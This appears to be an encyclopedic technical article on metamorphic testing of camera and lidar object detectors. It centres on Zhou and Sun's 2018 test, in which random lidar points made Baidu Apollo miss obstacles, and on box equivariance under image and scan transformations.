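# Metamorphic relations for object detection and lidar point-cloud perception

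## Object detection, lidar scans and testing without the right answer

An object detector is a program that takes a camera image or a laser scan and returns a list of the objects in the scene. Self-driving cars use detectors to find other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The usual way to test a detector is to have people mark the right answers on a set of images or scans and count how often the detector agrees with them, which is slow and costly. Metamorphic testing needs no marked answers. The tester changes an input in a known way, such as mirroring a photograph or adding simulated rain, runs the detector on both versions, and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. The expected relationship is called a metamorphic relation. In 2018 two researchers used one to show that a few stray laser points could make Baidu's Apollo driving software miss obstacles. Testers have since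 applied others to camera detectors, lidar detectors and systems that combine the two.

### What a detector returns

For a photograph, the detector's output is a list with one entry per detected object. Wang (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, writes each entry as a triple (b, l, c), where b is the bounding box (the rectangle around the object), l is a class label such as "car", and c is a confidence score, normally between 0 and 1. Detectors produce many more candidate boxes than there are objects, and most score low, so a confidence threshold determines which to discard. With a threshold of 0.5, a box that scores 0.52 is kept and one that scores 0.48 is discarded, so an object can vanish from the output when its score has hardly changed.

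A lidar (short for light detection and ranging) measures distance by firing laser pulses in known directions and timing their reflections. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, so the surface that reflected it is about 30 metres away. The direction and distance fix a point in space. A lidar on the roof of a car sweeps its lasers through a full circle, typically ten times a second, and each sweep produces a point cloud. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) describes a point as three coordinates (x, y, z) and an intensity, the strength of the returned light. The sweeps used in that paper come from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, and contain between 100,000 and 120,000 points each. Few of those points fall on any one distant object, because the beams spread apart as they travel, and a surface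 hidden behind another returns no points.

A lidar detector takes a point cloud and returns cuboids, each with a position, size, heading, class and confidence. Apollo's detector adds up the confidence of all the points in a region and discards the object if the total is below a threshold. Pham and colleagues found that removing one or two points could push the total below that threshold.

### Scoring a box and scoring a detector

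Testers use intersection over union (IoU) to decide whether two boxes mark the same object. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high shares 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels with a copy shifted 20 pixels to the right. Together they cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 pixels, so their IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67. For cuboids, the calculation uses volumes instead of areas. Pham and colleagues follow the convention that a detected car counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.7, while a pedestrian or cyclist needs only 0.5. An IoU of 0.67 would be enough for a cyclist but not for a car.

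Average precision (AP) extends this from a single box to all the boxes a detector returns for one class. A box that overlaps a real object of its class by more than the IoU cut-off is a true positive; any other box is a false positive. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found. As the tester lowers the confidence threshold, recall rises and precision tends to fall, and AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose an image contains two cars and the detector returns three car boxes: a correct one with a score of 0.9, a wrong one at 0.6 and a correct one at 0.4. When the threshold admits only the first box, precision is 1. Once it is low enough to admit the second correct box, two of the three boxes are right, so precision is 0.67. Each car accounts for half of the recall,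 so the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83, an AP of 83%. If the wrong box had scored lowest, AP would have been 100%, because the detector would have found both cars before the threshold admitted the wrong box. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes.

### The oracle problem

All of these scores require someone to know where the objects are. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as any procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. A payroll program has a simple oracle because an accountant can work out the right figure from the rules. Nobody can write down the rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, which is why people train neural networks to detect them.

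That leaves human judgement, which can cover only a limited amount of data. KITTI contains 7,481 labelled frames, equivalent to about twelve and a half minutes of continuous scanning at ten sweeps a second. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls manual labelling "notoriously expensive and laborious" and lists two alternatives that researchers have tried for perception. One is formal specification, in which the tester writes rules in a temporal logic, for example that a car detected ahead in one frame must also appear in the next. The other is metamorphic testing.

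Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed the technique for software in general. They started from the idea that a test the program appears to pass is still useful, because the tester can build the next test from it. For example, if a search engine returns 50,000 results for a query, nobody can check whether the list is complete. But if the tester adds a second condition to the query, every result of the narrower search must also appear in the broader one, and a script can check that. The original query is the source input, the narrower query is the follow-up input, and the requirement that one list contain the other is the metamorphic relation. Tang and colleagues give the example of a program that computes sines, which must return the same value for x and for π − x, whatever that value is. Once the tester has thought of a relation, it can serve as the oracle for any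 number of automatically generated pairs of inputs, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026).

However, a metamorphic relation is only a partial oracle. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and sound if it accepts only correct behaviour. The search-engine relation is complete, because no correct engine can break it. It is not sound, because an engine that returned an empty page for every query would pass. Likewise, a detector that never found anything would pass most relations for detectors.

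Before 2018, researchers had tried metamorphic testing on autonomous machines, but without checking lists of detected objects. A group at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland flew a simulated drone through obstacle layouts that it had rotated or shifted, and looked for differences in the drone's behaviour. The tool DeepTest altered the weather and lighting in road photographs and compared the steering angles that neural networks chose. Liu, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, credit it with exposing thousands of steering errors. Lists of boxes are harder to compare than steering angles, which are single numbers, and can be related in more ways.

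### Four forms of relation

Write D(x) for the detector's output on an input x, and T for the change that the tester makes.

Under an invariance relation, a change T to the input x should not affect the output of the detector D, so D(T(x)) = D(x). *TigAug*, a tool for testing traffic-light detectors, applies this relation to simulated weather and camera effects. For example, adding drizzle to an image should not change the detected color or position of a red light. The relation holds only for mild changes, since thick fog can hide the light even from a person.

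Other changes to the input should change the detected boxes in the same way, so that D(T(x)) = T(D(x)), a property called equivariance. In a photograph 1,000 pixels wide, a box that spans columns 100 to 200 should span columns 800 to 900 after mirroring. If the tester turns a whole point cloud by ten degrees, every cuboid should turn by ten degrees. *TigAug* (2025) also uses a relation of this form for images in which the tool has moved a traffic light or changed its state.

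When the tester adds something to the scene, the detector should keep what it had already found, so D(x) should be contained in D(T(x)). The Apollo test of 2018 used this form, adding lidar points scattered outside the road area. Wang's version for photographs is stricter. He pastes a new object where it overlaps nothing, removes that object's box from the output, and requires the rest to equal the original output, so both lost and invented objects break the relation. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which concerns vehicles that share their sensor data, requires the new object to appear in the output. It also has a relation for deletion, in which the removed object must disappear and the others must stay. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) describes a lidar tool, MetaLiDAR, with relations for inserting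 an object, deleting one, and applying an affine transformation such as a shift or a rotation to one, which moves its box.

The remaining form of relation compares successive video frames. If the detector finds an object in one frame, it should also find it in the next, in a slightly different position. The tester does not have to alter anything, because the camera supplies both inputs, but the relation has to allow for changes in the scene, such as a car driving out of view or passing behind a lorry. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) mentions a variant in which a system should recognise the same objects whether a video runs forwards or backwards. A detector that processes each frame separately satisfies this automatically, so the test can only catch errors in systems that carry information from frame to frame.

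### Comparing two outputs

None of these equations holds exactly. Boxes shift by a pixel or two for unimportant reasons, and both Wang and *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* reject strict equality because it would cause many false alarms. Testers usually match boxes instead. The tester applies the expected change to the source boxes (mirroring them, for instance, if the follow-up image is mirrored), then pairs each one with the follow-up box of the same class that overlaps it most, using no box twice. A pair is accepted only if its IoU reaches a cut-off. A source box without a partner counts as missing, a follow-up box without a partner counts as extra, and a pair that overlaps too little counts as displaced.

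The table shows a made-up case. The source is a street photograph and the follow-up is the same photograph with light rain added, so the output should not change. The table lists each box's left and right edges, and the top and bottom edges are the same in both outputs.

| Source output | Follow-up output | IoU | Result with a cut-off of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 100 to 200 | Car, 100 to 200 | 1.00 | Matched |
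| Car, 400 to 500 | Car, 420 to 520 | 0.67 | Displaced |
| Pedestrian, 300 to 320 | none | – | Missing |
| none | Pedestrian, 600 to 620 | – | Extra |

Both outputs contain two cars and one pedestrian, so a tester who compared only the number of boxes, even class by class, would find nothing wrong. But the pedestrian at 300 has disappeared, and another has appeared 300 pixels away. Counting is easier to program, and the 2018 Apollo test relied on it. A drop in the count proves that something went missing, but an object can also go missing without changing the count.

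Wang instead treats the source output as the ground truth, computes the mAP of the follow-up output against it, and reports a violation whenever the result is below 100%. This catches missing objects, wrong labels and boxes that have moved too far, which he calls recognition, classification and localisation failures. However, it misses an extra box that scores lower than all the correct boxes of its class, because such a box leaves AP at 100%.

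Testers choose how much drift to tolerate, and violation rates depend so heavily on this tolerance that they are hard to interpret without it. In the steering tests by Liu and colleagues, one network broke the relations in 37.8% of cases with a tolerance of 0.01 and in 7.3% with a tolerance of 0.05. For detectors, *SETA* (2026) uses a single IoU threshold, whereas *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) grades every change in confidence or box position as minor, small, moderate or large and counts only the last two grades as violations.

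### Violations, faults and hazards

A violation is a pair of outputs that breaks the relation. For the sine program, a violation proves that the program is wrong, because sin(x) = sin(π − x) holds for every x. For a detector, a violation is weaker evidence of an error. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a tester can flag a violation without checking whether either output is correct. In the toy example, the pedestrian at 300 may have been a lamp post that the detector got wrong in the clear photograph and right in the rain. Or the simulated rain may have hidden the pedestrian so completely that no detector or person could have found them.

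A fault is a detection that is wrong about the scene, and somebody has to look at the scene to establish one. There can be far more violations than faults. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the researchers inspected 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. That figure should not be applied to object detection, because it comes from language tasks, in which a question may have several right answers. It still shows why a count of violations alone is weak evidence.

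Some detectors give different results on the same input, so a relation can be violated even when the tester's change had no effect. Pham and colleagues ran their lidar detectors five times on identical scans. PointPillar returned the same result every time, but PointRCNN varied by four to seven detected objects from run to run. When they then removed one point in every 10,000, PointRCNN's detections differed from the original by 17 objects, so perhaps a quarter to two fifths of that difference was the detector's own variation. Whole driving systems vary too. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many of its simulated Apollo failures could not be fully reproduced with the same settings, and *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) attributes small differences between runs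 to non-deterministic algorithms in the modules. To measure this variation, a tester can run the system again on the unchanged input as a control and compare the two results in the same way as for an altered input. If 3% of control pairs break the relation and 5% of altered pairs do, the alteration accounts for about two percentage points.

A hazard is unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by a fault. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes one in simulation. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that accounted for them, then lost the detection for a few frames and planned a new path without it. When Apollo detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid a collision. In another run, the car stopped for an obstacle that did not exist. Many faults cause no hazard. For example, if the detector misses a parked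 car on the far side of a crash barrier, the error is unlikely to change where the vehicle drives.

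## 2018: Random lidar points that hid obstacles from Baidu Apollo

Zhou and Sun (2019), in *Metamorphic testing of driverless cars*, tested Apollo, the driving software that the Chinese technology company Baidu runs in its own self-driving cars and offers to other developers. They added random points outside the road area to lidar scans that Baidu's engineers had recorded on the road, then compared the number of obstacles that Apollo detected before and after. The number fell in 27 of 1,000 scans when they added 10 points, and in 335 of 1,000 scans when they added 1,000 points.

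### How Apollo turns a scan into obstacles

Apollo's perception module detects obstacles and reads traffic lights. Obstacle detection uses a lidar subsystem, a radar subsystem and a fusion step that combines their results. Zhou and Sun tested only the lidar subsystem, but they expected their method to work on other sensors too. *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (2023) later applied metamorphic testing to the cameras.

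According to Apollo's documentation page *3D Obstacle Perception*, the lidar subsystem works in five steps, beginning with a map filter. Apollo's detailed map stores road surfaces and junctions as polygons, and the area inside them is the region of interest (ROI). The filter lays a grid of 25-centimetre cells over the surroundings, out to 70 metres on each side of the lidar, and marks each cell as inside or outside the ROI. It then looks up the cell of every lidar point. This should remove trees and buildings beside the road. However, the grid has no vertical dimension, and the code explained in Xie's (2019) *Perception LiDAR Obstacles HD Map RoI Filter* uses only a point's x and y coordinates for the lookup, so a leaf five metres above the lane counts as inside the ROI.

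Next comes the segmentation network, which decides which points belong to which obstacle. Apollo divides a square that reaches 60 metres from the lidar on each side into 512 × 512 cells, each about 23 centimetres wide, and computes eight numbers for every cell:

- the height of the highest point in the cell, and that point's intensity
- the mean height and mean intensity of the points
- the number of points
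- the direction and distance of the cell from the lidar
- whether the cell contains any points at all.

A convolutional neural network processes this grid like an image with eight colour channels. It shrinks the grid and then enlarges it, so its prediction for one cell also depends on the surrounding cells. For each cell, the network estimates the probability that the cell belongs to an object, the position of that object's centre, the object's height and class, and a score that Apollo later uses as the confidence. Apollo ignores cells with an object probability below 0.5, links each remaining cell to its predicted centre, and groups linked cells into candidate obstacles. It then discards any candidate with a confidence below 0.1 or fewer than three points. The documentation defines a candidate's confidence as an average over its cells, whereas Pham and colleagues describe it as a total.

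The box builder then fits a box around the points of each remaining obstacle. Since a lidar detects only the near sides of an object, the builder tries each edge of the visible outline as a side of the box and keeps the box with the smallest area.

The last two steps work across several scans. A tracker links obstacles from one scan to the next, and a smoothing step stops an obstacle's class from switching back and forth. Zhou and Sun left these two out because they considered the first three steps the most critical, so their results concern single scans.

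### The relation and the test scans

Zhou and Sun derived their relation from the description of the map filter. Let A be a scan, and let A′ be the same scan with a few extra points at random positions outside the ROI. Let O and O′ be the sets of obstacles that Apollo detects in A and A′. The relation requires O ⊆ O′, so every obstacle detected in A must also be detected in A′. The extra points could stand for particles in the air or sensor noise. Zhou and Sun give the example of a small insect 100 metres away, which should not stop the car from detecting a pedestrian in front of it.

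The documentation would justify a stricter relation. If the filter removes every point outside the ROI before the network runs, the network receives the same input in both cases, so O and O′ should be identical. Unlike Zhou and Sun's relation, this one would also catch false obstacles on the road caused by points beside it. Those obstacles can make a car brake unnecessarily.

The scans came from an 8.93-gigabyte demonstration file on Baidu's data platform. Baidu's engineers had recorded it with a Velodyne HDL-64E lidar on the morning of 6 September 2017. Zhou and Sun ran three series of tests, each on 1,000 scans drawn at random from the file. They ran Apollo on every scan to obtain its ROI and obstacles, then added 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the series. They chose each point's height at random between the lowest and highest points of the original scan, and chose its intensity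 in a similar way. They then ran Apollo on the altered scans, for a total of 6,000 runs.

This procedure combines metamorphic testing with fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program large numbers of random inputs. A fuzzer normally detects only crashes and hangs, so it would miss a calculator that returns 3 for 1 + 1 or a perception system that overlooks a pedestrian and keeps running. The metamorphic relation gave Zhou and Sun a way to check the output of each random test.

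### What the tests found

| Points added | Share of a 100,000-point scan | Scans with fewer obstacles afterwards | 95% confidence interval | Rate if each point acted independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) | 1.9% to 3.9% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 121 of 1,000 (12.1%) | 10.2% to 14.3% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 335 of 1,000 (33.5%) | 30.6% to 36.5% | 94% |

The last two columns are calculated from Zhou and Sun's counts. For 27 in 1,000, the standard error is √(0.027 × 0.973 / 1,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range of 1.7% to 3.7%. Every range in the table uses the Wilson method, which is more accurate for small proportions and gives 1.9% to 3.9% here.

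These intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that the 1,000 scans are independent, and all the scans came from one recording. If the file stores each point as four 4-byte numbers (three coordinates and an intensity), a scan of 100,000 points takes up 1.6 megabytes, and the file can hold at most about 5,600 scans. At ten scans a second, that is a little over nine minutes of driving, so the 1,000 scans in a series would be about half a second apart on average. A car that Apollo follows for a minute would then appear in about a hundred of them. The 27 drops might involve only a handful of obstacles, and a recording from another road could give a noticeably different rate.

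The last column of the table shows the rates expected if each added point had the same small, independent chance of causing a drop. A rate of 2.7% for 10 points implies a chance of about 0.27% per point, so 100 points would cause a drop in 24% of scans and 1,000 points in 94%. The actual rates rose much more slowly, possibly because the drops were concentrated in scans with an obstacle that Apollo only just recognised. Once Apollo missed that obstacle, further points would make little difference, and scans without one would be hard to disturb. Some of the drops at 10 points may also have been unrelated to the added points, or false obstacles may have offset lost ones in the count when there were many added points.

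Apollo sorts obstacles into cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects. Zhou and Sun also compared the counts for each class and found drops in all four, most often for cars, followed by pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects. Cars are not necessarily the easiest obstacles to hide, because roads usually have more cars than cyclists, and a scan without a cyclist cannot lose one. A class count also falls when Apollo still detects the obstacle but changes its label, for example from "car" to "unknown".

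Zhou and Sun illustrate two of the violations with before-and-after pictures. In one, three cars inside the ROI disappeared from the output after 1,000 points were added outside it. In the other, a pedestrian inside the ROI disappeared after only 10 were added.

### What a count of obstacles can miss

Zhou and Sun compared only the sizes of the two sets of detected obstacles, |O| and |O′|, without matching individual obstacles between them. If O is contained in O′, |O| cannot be larger than |O′|, so they recorded a violation whenever |O| > |O′|.

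This check is weaker than the relation because it misses a lost obstacle if a false one appears in the same output, as with the two pedestrians in the made-up street photograph. This is more likely with 1,000 added points than with 10, because more points create more chances for false obstacles. The 33.5% is therefore best read as a lower limit on how often the relation failed in those scans.

Some drops in the count, however, could be harmless. Apollo builds obstacles by grouping cells, so a small change in the predicted centres could merge two pedestrians walking side by side into one group. The count would fall from two to one, and O would no longer be contained in O′, but a box would still surround both people, and a planner that steers around it would avoid them both. Zhou and Sun do not report how many of the drops were mergers of this kind, although the three missing cars and the missing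 pedestrian in their pictures were not mergers.

The scans also had no labels, so the counts do not show which of the two outputs was wrong. But the added points do not change what is on the road. If an obstacle appears in only one output, Apollo either detected something that wasn't there or missed a real obstacle in the other output. The violations are therefore stronger evidence of faults than violations from, say, simulated fog, which may hide a pedestrian from any detector. The article does not break down the 483 drops into missed obstacles and false detections.

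### No control runs

Zhou and Sun do not report any control runs. All 6,000 of their runs went into the 3,000 pairs of original and altered scans, so some of the violations they found may come from variation in Apollo's own output.

Apollo's output probably varied little between runs on the same scan. The documented steps up to the box builder involve no random sampling, and each scan is processed without the tracker's memory of earlier scans. But a graphics processor can produce slightly different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order, so an obstacle whose confidence is very close to a threshold may be detected in one run and missed in another.

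The three series partly substitute for a control. If random variation alone caused drops in some scans, the share of scans affected should be about the same whether the tester adds 10 points or 1,000. That share is therefore unlikely to be much higher than the 2.7% seen at 10 points, or 3.9% at the upper end of the interval. Even at 3.9%, the added points account for roughly 30 of the 33.5 percentage points in the last series and about 8 of the 12.1 in the middle one.

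No similar argument applies to the result for 10 points, where all 27 drops could in principle be variation, including the missing pedestrian in the picture. Zhou and Sun emphasise this result most, writing that 10 random points could cause a driverless car to miss an obstacle "with 2.7% probability". Running Apollo a second time on the 1,000 unaltered scans would have shown whether variation could explain the drops.

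### Whether a lidar could return such points

Zhou and Sun placed their points at random positions, and a real lidar could not have returned most of them. A lidar measures distance only along the directions in which it fires. The HDL-64E has 64 lasers that together cover a vertical angle of 26.8 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 0.43 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of about 37 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, and an insect inside that gap returns nothing. The light also can't reach many positions beside a road because a wall, hedge or parked van blocks it. When a raindrop or insect does reflect a pulse, the lidar usually records that instead of the surface behind it. This moves an existing point, whereas Zhou and Sun only added points.

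Detectors may not treat such impossible points differently from real ones. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Jiachen Sun, Yulong Cao and colleagues (2020) examined three detectors, including the one in Apollo 5.0. They found that the detectors generally ignore that solid objects block the view of whatever is behind them and that the pattern of points on an object depends on its distance. An attacker who can inject false returns into a lidar can therefore make the detectors report an obstacle that does not exist, using almost two orders of magnitude fewer points than a real one would produce.

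Adding random points is a fair test of whether Apollo's output depends on points it should ignore, but it doesn't reliably show how often this would happen on the road. A swarm of insects or a cloud of dust would produce points that are close together, lie along the beams and replace other points. The rates of 2.7%, 12.1% and 33.5% are for Zhou and Sun's random scattering, and rates in real dust could be higher or lower.

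### How points outside the road could matter

If the map filter worked as the documentation describes, the network would have received exactly the same points in both runs, so the added points should have had no effect. In that case, oversensitivity in the network could not explain the 33.5% rate.

The most likely explanation is a setting called `use_full_cloud`, which is listed in a table further down the same documentation page and is on by default. According to the page's text, only the points inside the ROI go into the segmentation step. But when this setting is on, Apollo computes the eight numbers for each cell from all the points in the original scan. The page also lists two inputs for the segmentation step, the point cloud and a list of the points inside the ROI, which fits this explanation. The ROI filter would then determine which points can become part of an obstacle, but not which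 points are used to compute the network's input.

In that case, a single stray point can change the network's input considerably. The grid has 262,144 cells and a scan has little more than 100,000 points, so most cells are empty. A point that lands in an empty cell changes six of the cell's eight numbers, all but its direction and distance. A point in an occupied cell can also matter. If a cell beside the road contains four points on a kerb, each 0.2 metres high, and the tester adds a point at 3 metres, the cell's maximum height rises from 0.2 to 3 metres and its mean height from 0.2 to 0.76 metres. Because the network's prediction for each cell depends on neighbouring cells, this can alter the result for a pedestrian standing just inside the ROI. If the object probability then falls below 0.5 in enough of the pedestrian's cells, the remaining cells may have too few points or too little confidence,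 and Apollo discards the pedestrian. Distant pedestrians are especially easy to lose because they reflect only a few points, and in the tests by Pham and colleagues a difference of one or two points could be enough.

With the documented settings, the network's grid extends 60 metres from the lidar on each side and 85 metres to its corners. An insect 100 metres away would be outside the grid and could not affect the network, but one ten metres from the kerb could.

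Points just beyond the edge of the road could also pass through the filter, because it works with cells 25 centimetres wide and such a point may fall into a cell marked as inside. Few of Zhou and Sun's points would have landed in that strip, which is very narrow compared with the area in which they scattered them. If they used Apollo's own grid to decide what was outside, no points would have passed through this way.

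Apollo's public code only partly supports the main explanation. In the excerpts that Xie discusses, Apollo copies the points inside the ROI into a separate cloud without deleting the original in that step, so both clouds are available to later steps. But the walkthrough covers only the filter, not the call that starts the network, so it does not establish which cloud the network read. The default for `use_full_cloud` may also have been different when Zhou and Sun ran their tests. They do not name the software version they tested, and their scans came from a demonstration file for version 1.5, while the index of Apollo's documentation includes installation guides up to version 3.0. It is therefore a well-supported inference, but not an established fact, that the network read the unfiltered scan. Anyone with the same version could check it by switching `use_full_cloud` off and repeating the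 tests. If the violations disappeared, the setting would be the cause.

If the inference is right, Apollo's designers may have meant the network to process points from the road's surroundings, and the fault is in the documentation as much as in the code. The result would still be a safety concern, because a pedestrian in the road should remain detectable when a few points appear beside the road, however the software is organised.

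### Baidu's reply and the Uber crash

Zhou and Sun reported the problem to the Apollo team on 10 March 2018, as issue 3341 on Apollo's GitHub page. On 19 March, the team acknowledged that "It might happen" and suggested fine-tuning the model with data augmentation, which means training the network further on altered copies of its training scans. Zhou and Sun pointed out that the scans that had caused the failures could be used for this.

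The proposed remedy, retraining the network to ignore stray points, also suggests that the points reached the network, since retraining would be useless if the filter had already removed them. Retraining might well make the failures rarer but would not guarantee that they stop, whereas filtering out the points before the network ran would make its input independent of them. Baidu's reply gave no figures on how often the problem occurred and reported no test of the remedy.

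It is also unclear how closely the tested software matched the software in Baidu's cars. Zhou and Sun describe Apollo as the onboard software of Baidu's vehicles, but according to the documentation page, the supplied network is a sample for experiments only. A car would also have used the tracking and fusion steps that the tests left out. The tracker follows obstacles over time, and the fusion step keeps an obstacle as long as at least one sensor still reports it, so radar might have compensated if the lidar subsystem lost a pedestrian for a tenth of a second. Zhou and Sun call the errors they found "fatal", but no vehicle moved in their experiment, and they did not test whether the same obstacle stayed lost in consecutive scans.

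The timing largely explains the word "fatal". On 18 March 2018, eight days after the report to Baidu and about 24 hours before the reply, a self-driving Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, at about 10 p.m. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an autonomous vehicle. A police video showed that the car did not slow down or change course, although she was visible in front of it. Zhou and Sun open their March 2019 article in *Communications of the ACM* with the crash, and ask whether software could misinterpret lidar data so that a car fails to detect a pedestrian.

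Zhou and Sun did not test Uber's system, and they acknowledge that they had no access to it. They connect their work to the crash because both cars used the same model of lidar, Velodyne's HDL-64E. Velodyne said that the lidar could clearly image Herzberg and her bicycle, that it worked as well in the dark as in daylight, and that the rest of the system was responsible for deciding to brake. Velodyne had an interest in saying this, but the Apollo result is compatible with it. The failures that Zhou and Sun found arose in Baidu's processing of the scans, and Uber processed its scans with its own system. Their experiment shows that irrelevant lidar points could cause a driving system to fail to detect obstacles, but it is not evidence that this happened in Tempe.

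## From 2018: Boxes that must move when the image or scan is shifted, flipped or scaled

Zhou and Sun added points to a scan and expected the obstacles to stay where they were. A tester can also shift, mirror or resize a photograph, or turn a lidar scan, and expect every box to move with it. In May 2018, Azulay and Weiss's *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* showed that shifting a photograph by a single pixel could change a neural network's answer in up to 30% of cases. Those networks were classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph without drawing a box around it. Manfredi and Wang's *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) found that detectors were sensitive to such shifts too.

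### The expected boxes

The relation is the equivariance D(T(x)) = T(D(x)), so the tester needs a formula for where a box should be after each change T. For a photograph, let (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) be the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box, in pixels from the top left corner of the image. For a lidar scan, let (x, y, z, l, w, h, θ) be a cuboid's centre, length, width, height and heading, with the lidar at the origin, x pointing forward and y pointing left.

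| Change | Expected box |
|---|---|
| Photograph shifted a pixels right and b pixels down | (x₁ + a, y₁ + b, x₂ + a, y₂ + b) |
| Photograph W pixels wide, flipped left to right | (W − x₂, y₁, W − x₁, y₂) |
| Photograph scaled by a factor s | (s·x₁, s·y₁, s·x₂, s·y₂) |
| Scan turned counter-clockwise by φ about the vertical axis | (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ, z, l, w, h, θ + φ) |
| Scan mirrored left to right | (x, −y, z, l, w, h, −θ) |

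Suppose a car is 20 metres straight ahead and facing away. After the tester turns the scan by 10 degrees, the detector should find the car 19.7 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the left, with a heading of 10 degrees and the same size.

The flip formula assumes that x₁ and x₂ are the edges of the box. Some programs instead store the indices of its first and last pixel columns, counting from 0, and the flipped box then runs from W − 1 − x₂ to W − 1 − x₁. Mixing up the two conventions shifts every expected box by one pixel, which matters for small objects.

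### When a correct detector breaks the relation

Mirroring an image can change an object's correct label. A left-turn arrow becomes a right-turn arrow, so a detector with separate classes for the two should change its label. The text on a mirrored sign is unreadable, so a sign detector may be correct to reject it. A mirrored British street has cars driving on the right, which should not affect a car detector, because cars drive on the right in France too. But software that decides whether a car is in the wrong lane would have to change its answer.

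Shifting pushes part of the scene out of the picture. If a car spans columns 100 to 200 and the tester shifts the photograph 150 pixels to the left, the formula puts the car at −50 to 50, and the tester must cut the expected box off at 0. Even then the box may be too tall, because the part still in view may be the bonnet, which is lower than the roof. After a shift of 190 pixels only ten columns of bumper remain, and missing them should not count as an error. To avoid this, Manfredi and Wang place each photograph on a larger black canvas and shift it there, so nothing leaves the picture. The drawback is that few training photographs have black margins. For small images, *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) instead brings the pixels that leave on one side back in on the other.

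Scaling a photograph down removes detail. A pedestrian 40 pixels tall shrinks to 10 pixels at a quarter of the size, and may no longer be recognisable. Many detectors also resize every input to a fixed size before processing it. This can undo the scaling, in which case the test measures little more than the loss of detail.

Turning a photograph is harder still, because the boxes have to stay upright. Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, point out that the correct new box depends on the shape of the object, which the old box does not contain. The usual method is to turn the four corners of the old box and draw an upright box around them. A box of width w and height h that turns by θ then needs a new box of width w cos θ + h sin θ and height w sin θ + h cos θ. For a 100 × 50 box and a turn of 10 degrees, that is about 107 × 67 pixels. But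 if the object is an ellipse that just fits into the old box, it needs only

√(w² cos² θ + h² sin² θ) × √(w² sin² θ + h² cos² θ),

which is about 99 × 52. The larger box covers 7,137 square pixels and the smaller one, which lies inside it, 5,162, so their IoU is 0.72. A detector that draws the perfect box for the ellipse barely passes a cut-off of 0.7, and at 12 degrees it fails.

Kalra and colleagues call the box from the usual method the largest box. To find a better one, they generated random shapes that fit the same original box and searched for the shape whose rotated box best overlaps theirs on average. They found the ellipse, but even its box had an average IoU of only 0.73 with the others. They then trained detectors on rotated photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes, and tested them on photographs rotated by different amounts, using the objects' exact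 outlines to compute the true boxes. Detectors trained with largest-box labels had an AP of 35.2% on upright photographs and 28.4% at a rotation of about 10 degrees, compared with 38.2% and 36.8% for those trained with ellipse labels. A detector trained on oversized labels probably draws oversized boxes, so a metamorphic test that expects the largest box could pass that detector and fail a more accurate one.

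A tester can avoid the ambiguity by using quarter turns, which keep upright boxes upright, or by working from object outlines where they exist. Programs that locate body joints don't have this problem, because each joint is a point, which has only one possible position after rotation. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) includes a rotation rule for such programs.

### Small objects and the IoU cut-off

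A single IoU cut-off is stricter for small objects than for large ones. If a box of width w drifts sideways by d pixels, its IoU with the original is (w − d) / (w + d). A drift of 2 pixels gives 8/12, or 0.67, for a box 10 pixels wide, and 98/102, or 0.96, for a box 100 pixels wide. With a cut-off of 0.7, the small box may drift by about 1.8 pixels and the large one by about 17.6. Drift in two directions lowers the IoU further, to 0.47 for a 10 × 10 box that moves 2 pixels across and 2 pixels down.

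Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, took the boxes that the detector Mask R-CNN had drawn on COCO photographs and moved each by one pixel in a random direction. The mAP, which COCO averages over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, fell by 8.4%. It fell by 1.4% for large objects and by 23.1% for small ones, which cover less than 32 × 32 pixels. With only the 0.5 cut-off, the overall fall was 1.5%.

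A metamorphic test with a strict cut-off will therefore report many violations for distant pedestrians whose boxes have drifted by a pixel or two. Such drift is unlikely to matter for driving, but a pedestrian who disappears from the output does. To distinguish the two, a tester can allow every box a few pixels of drift regardless of its size, or count missing and displaced boxes separately.

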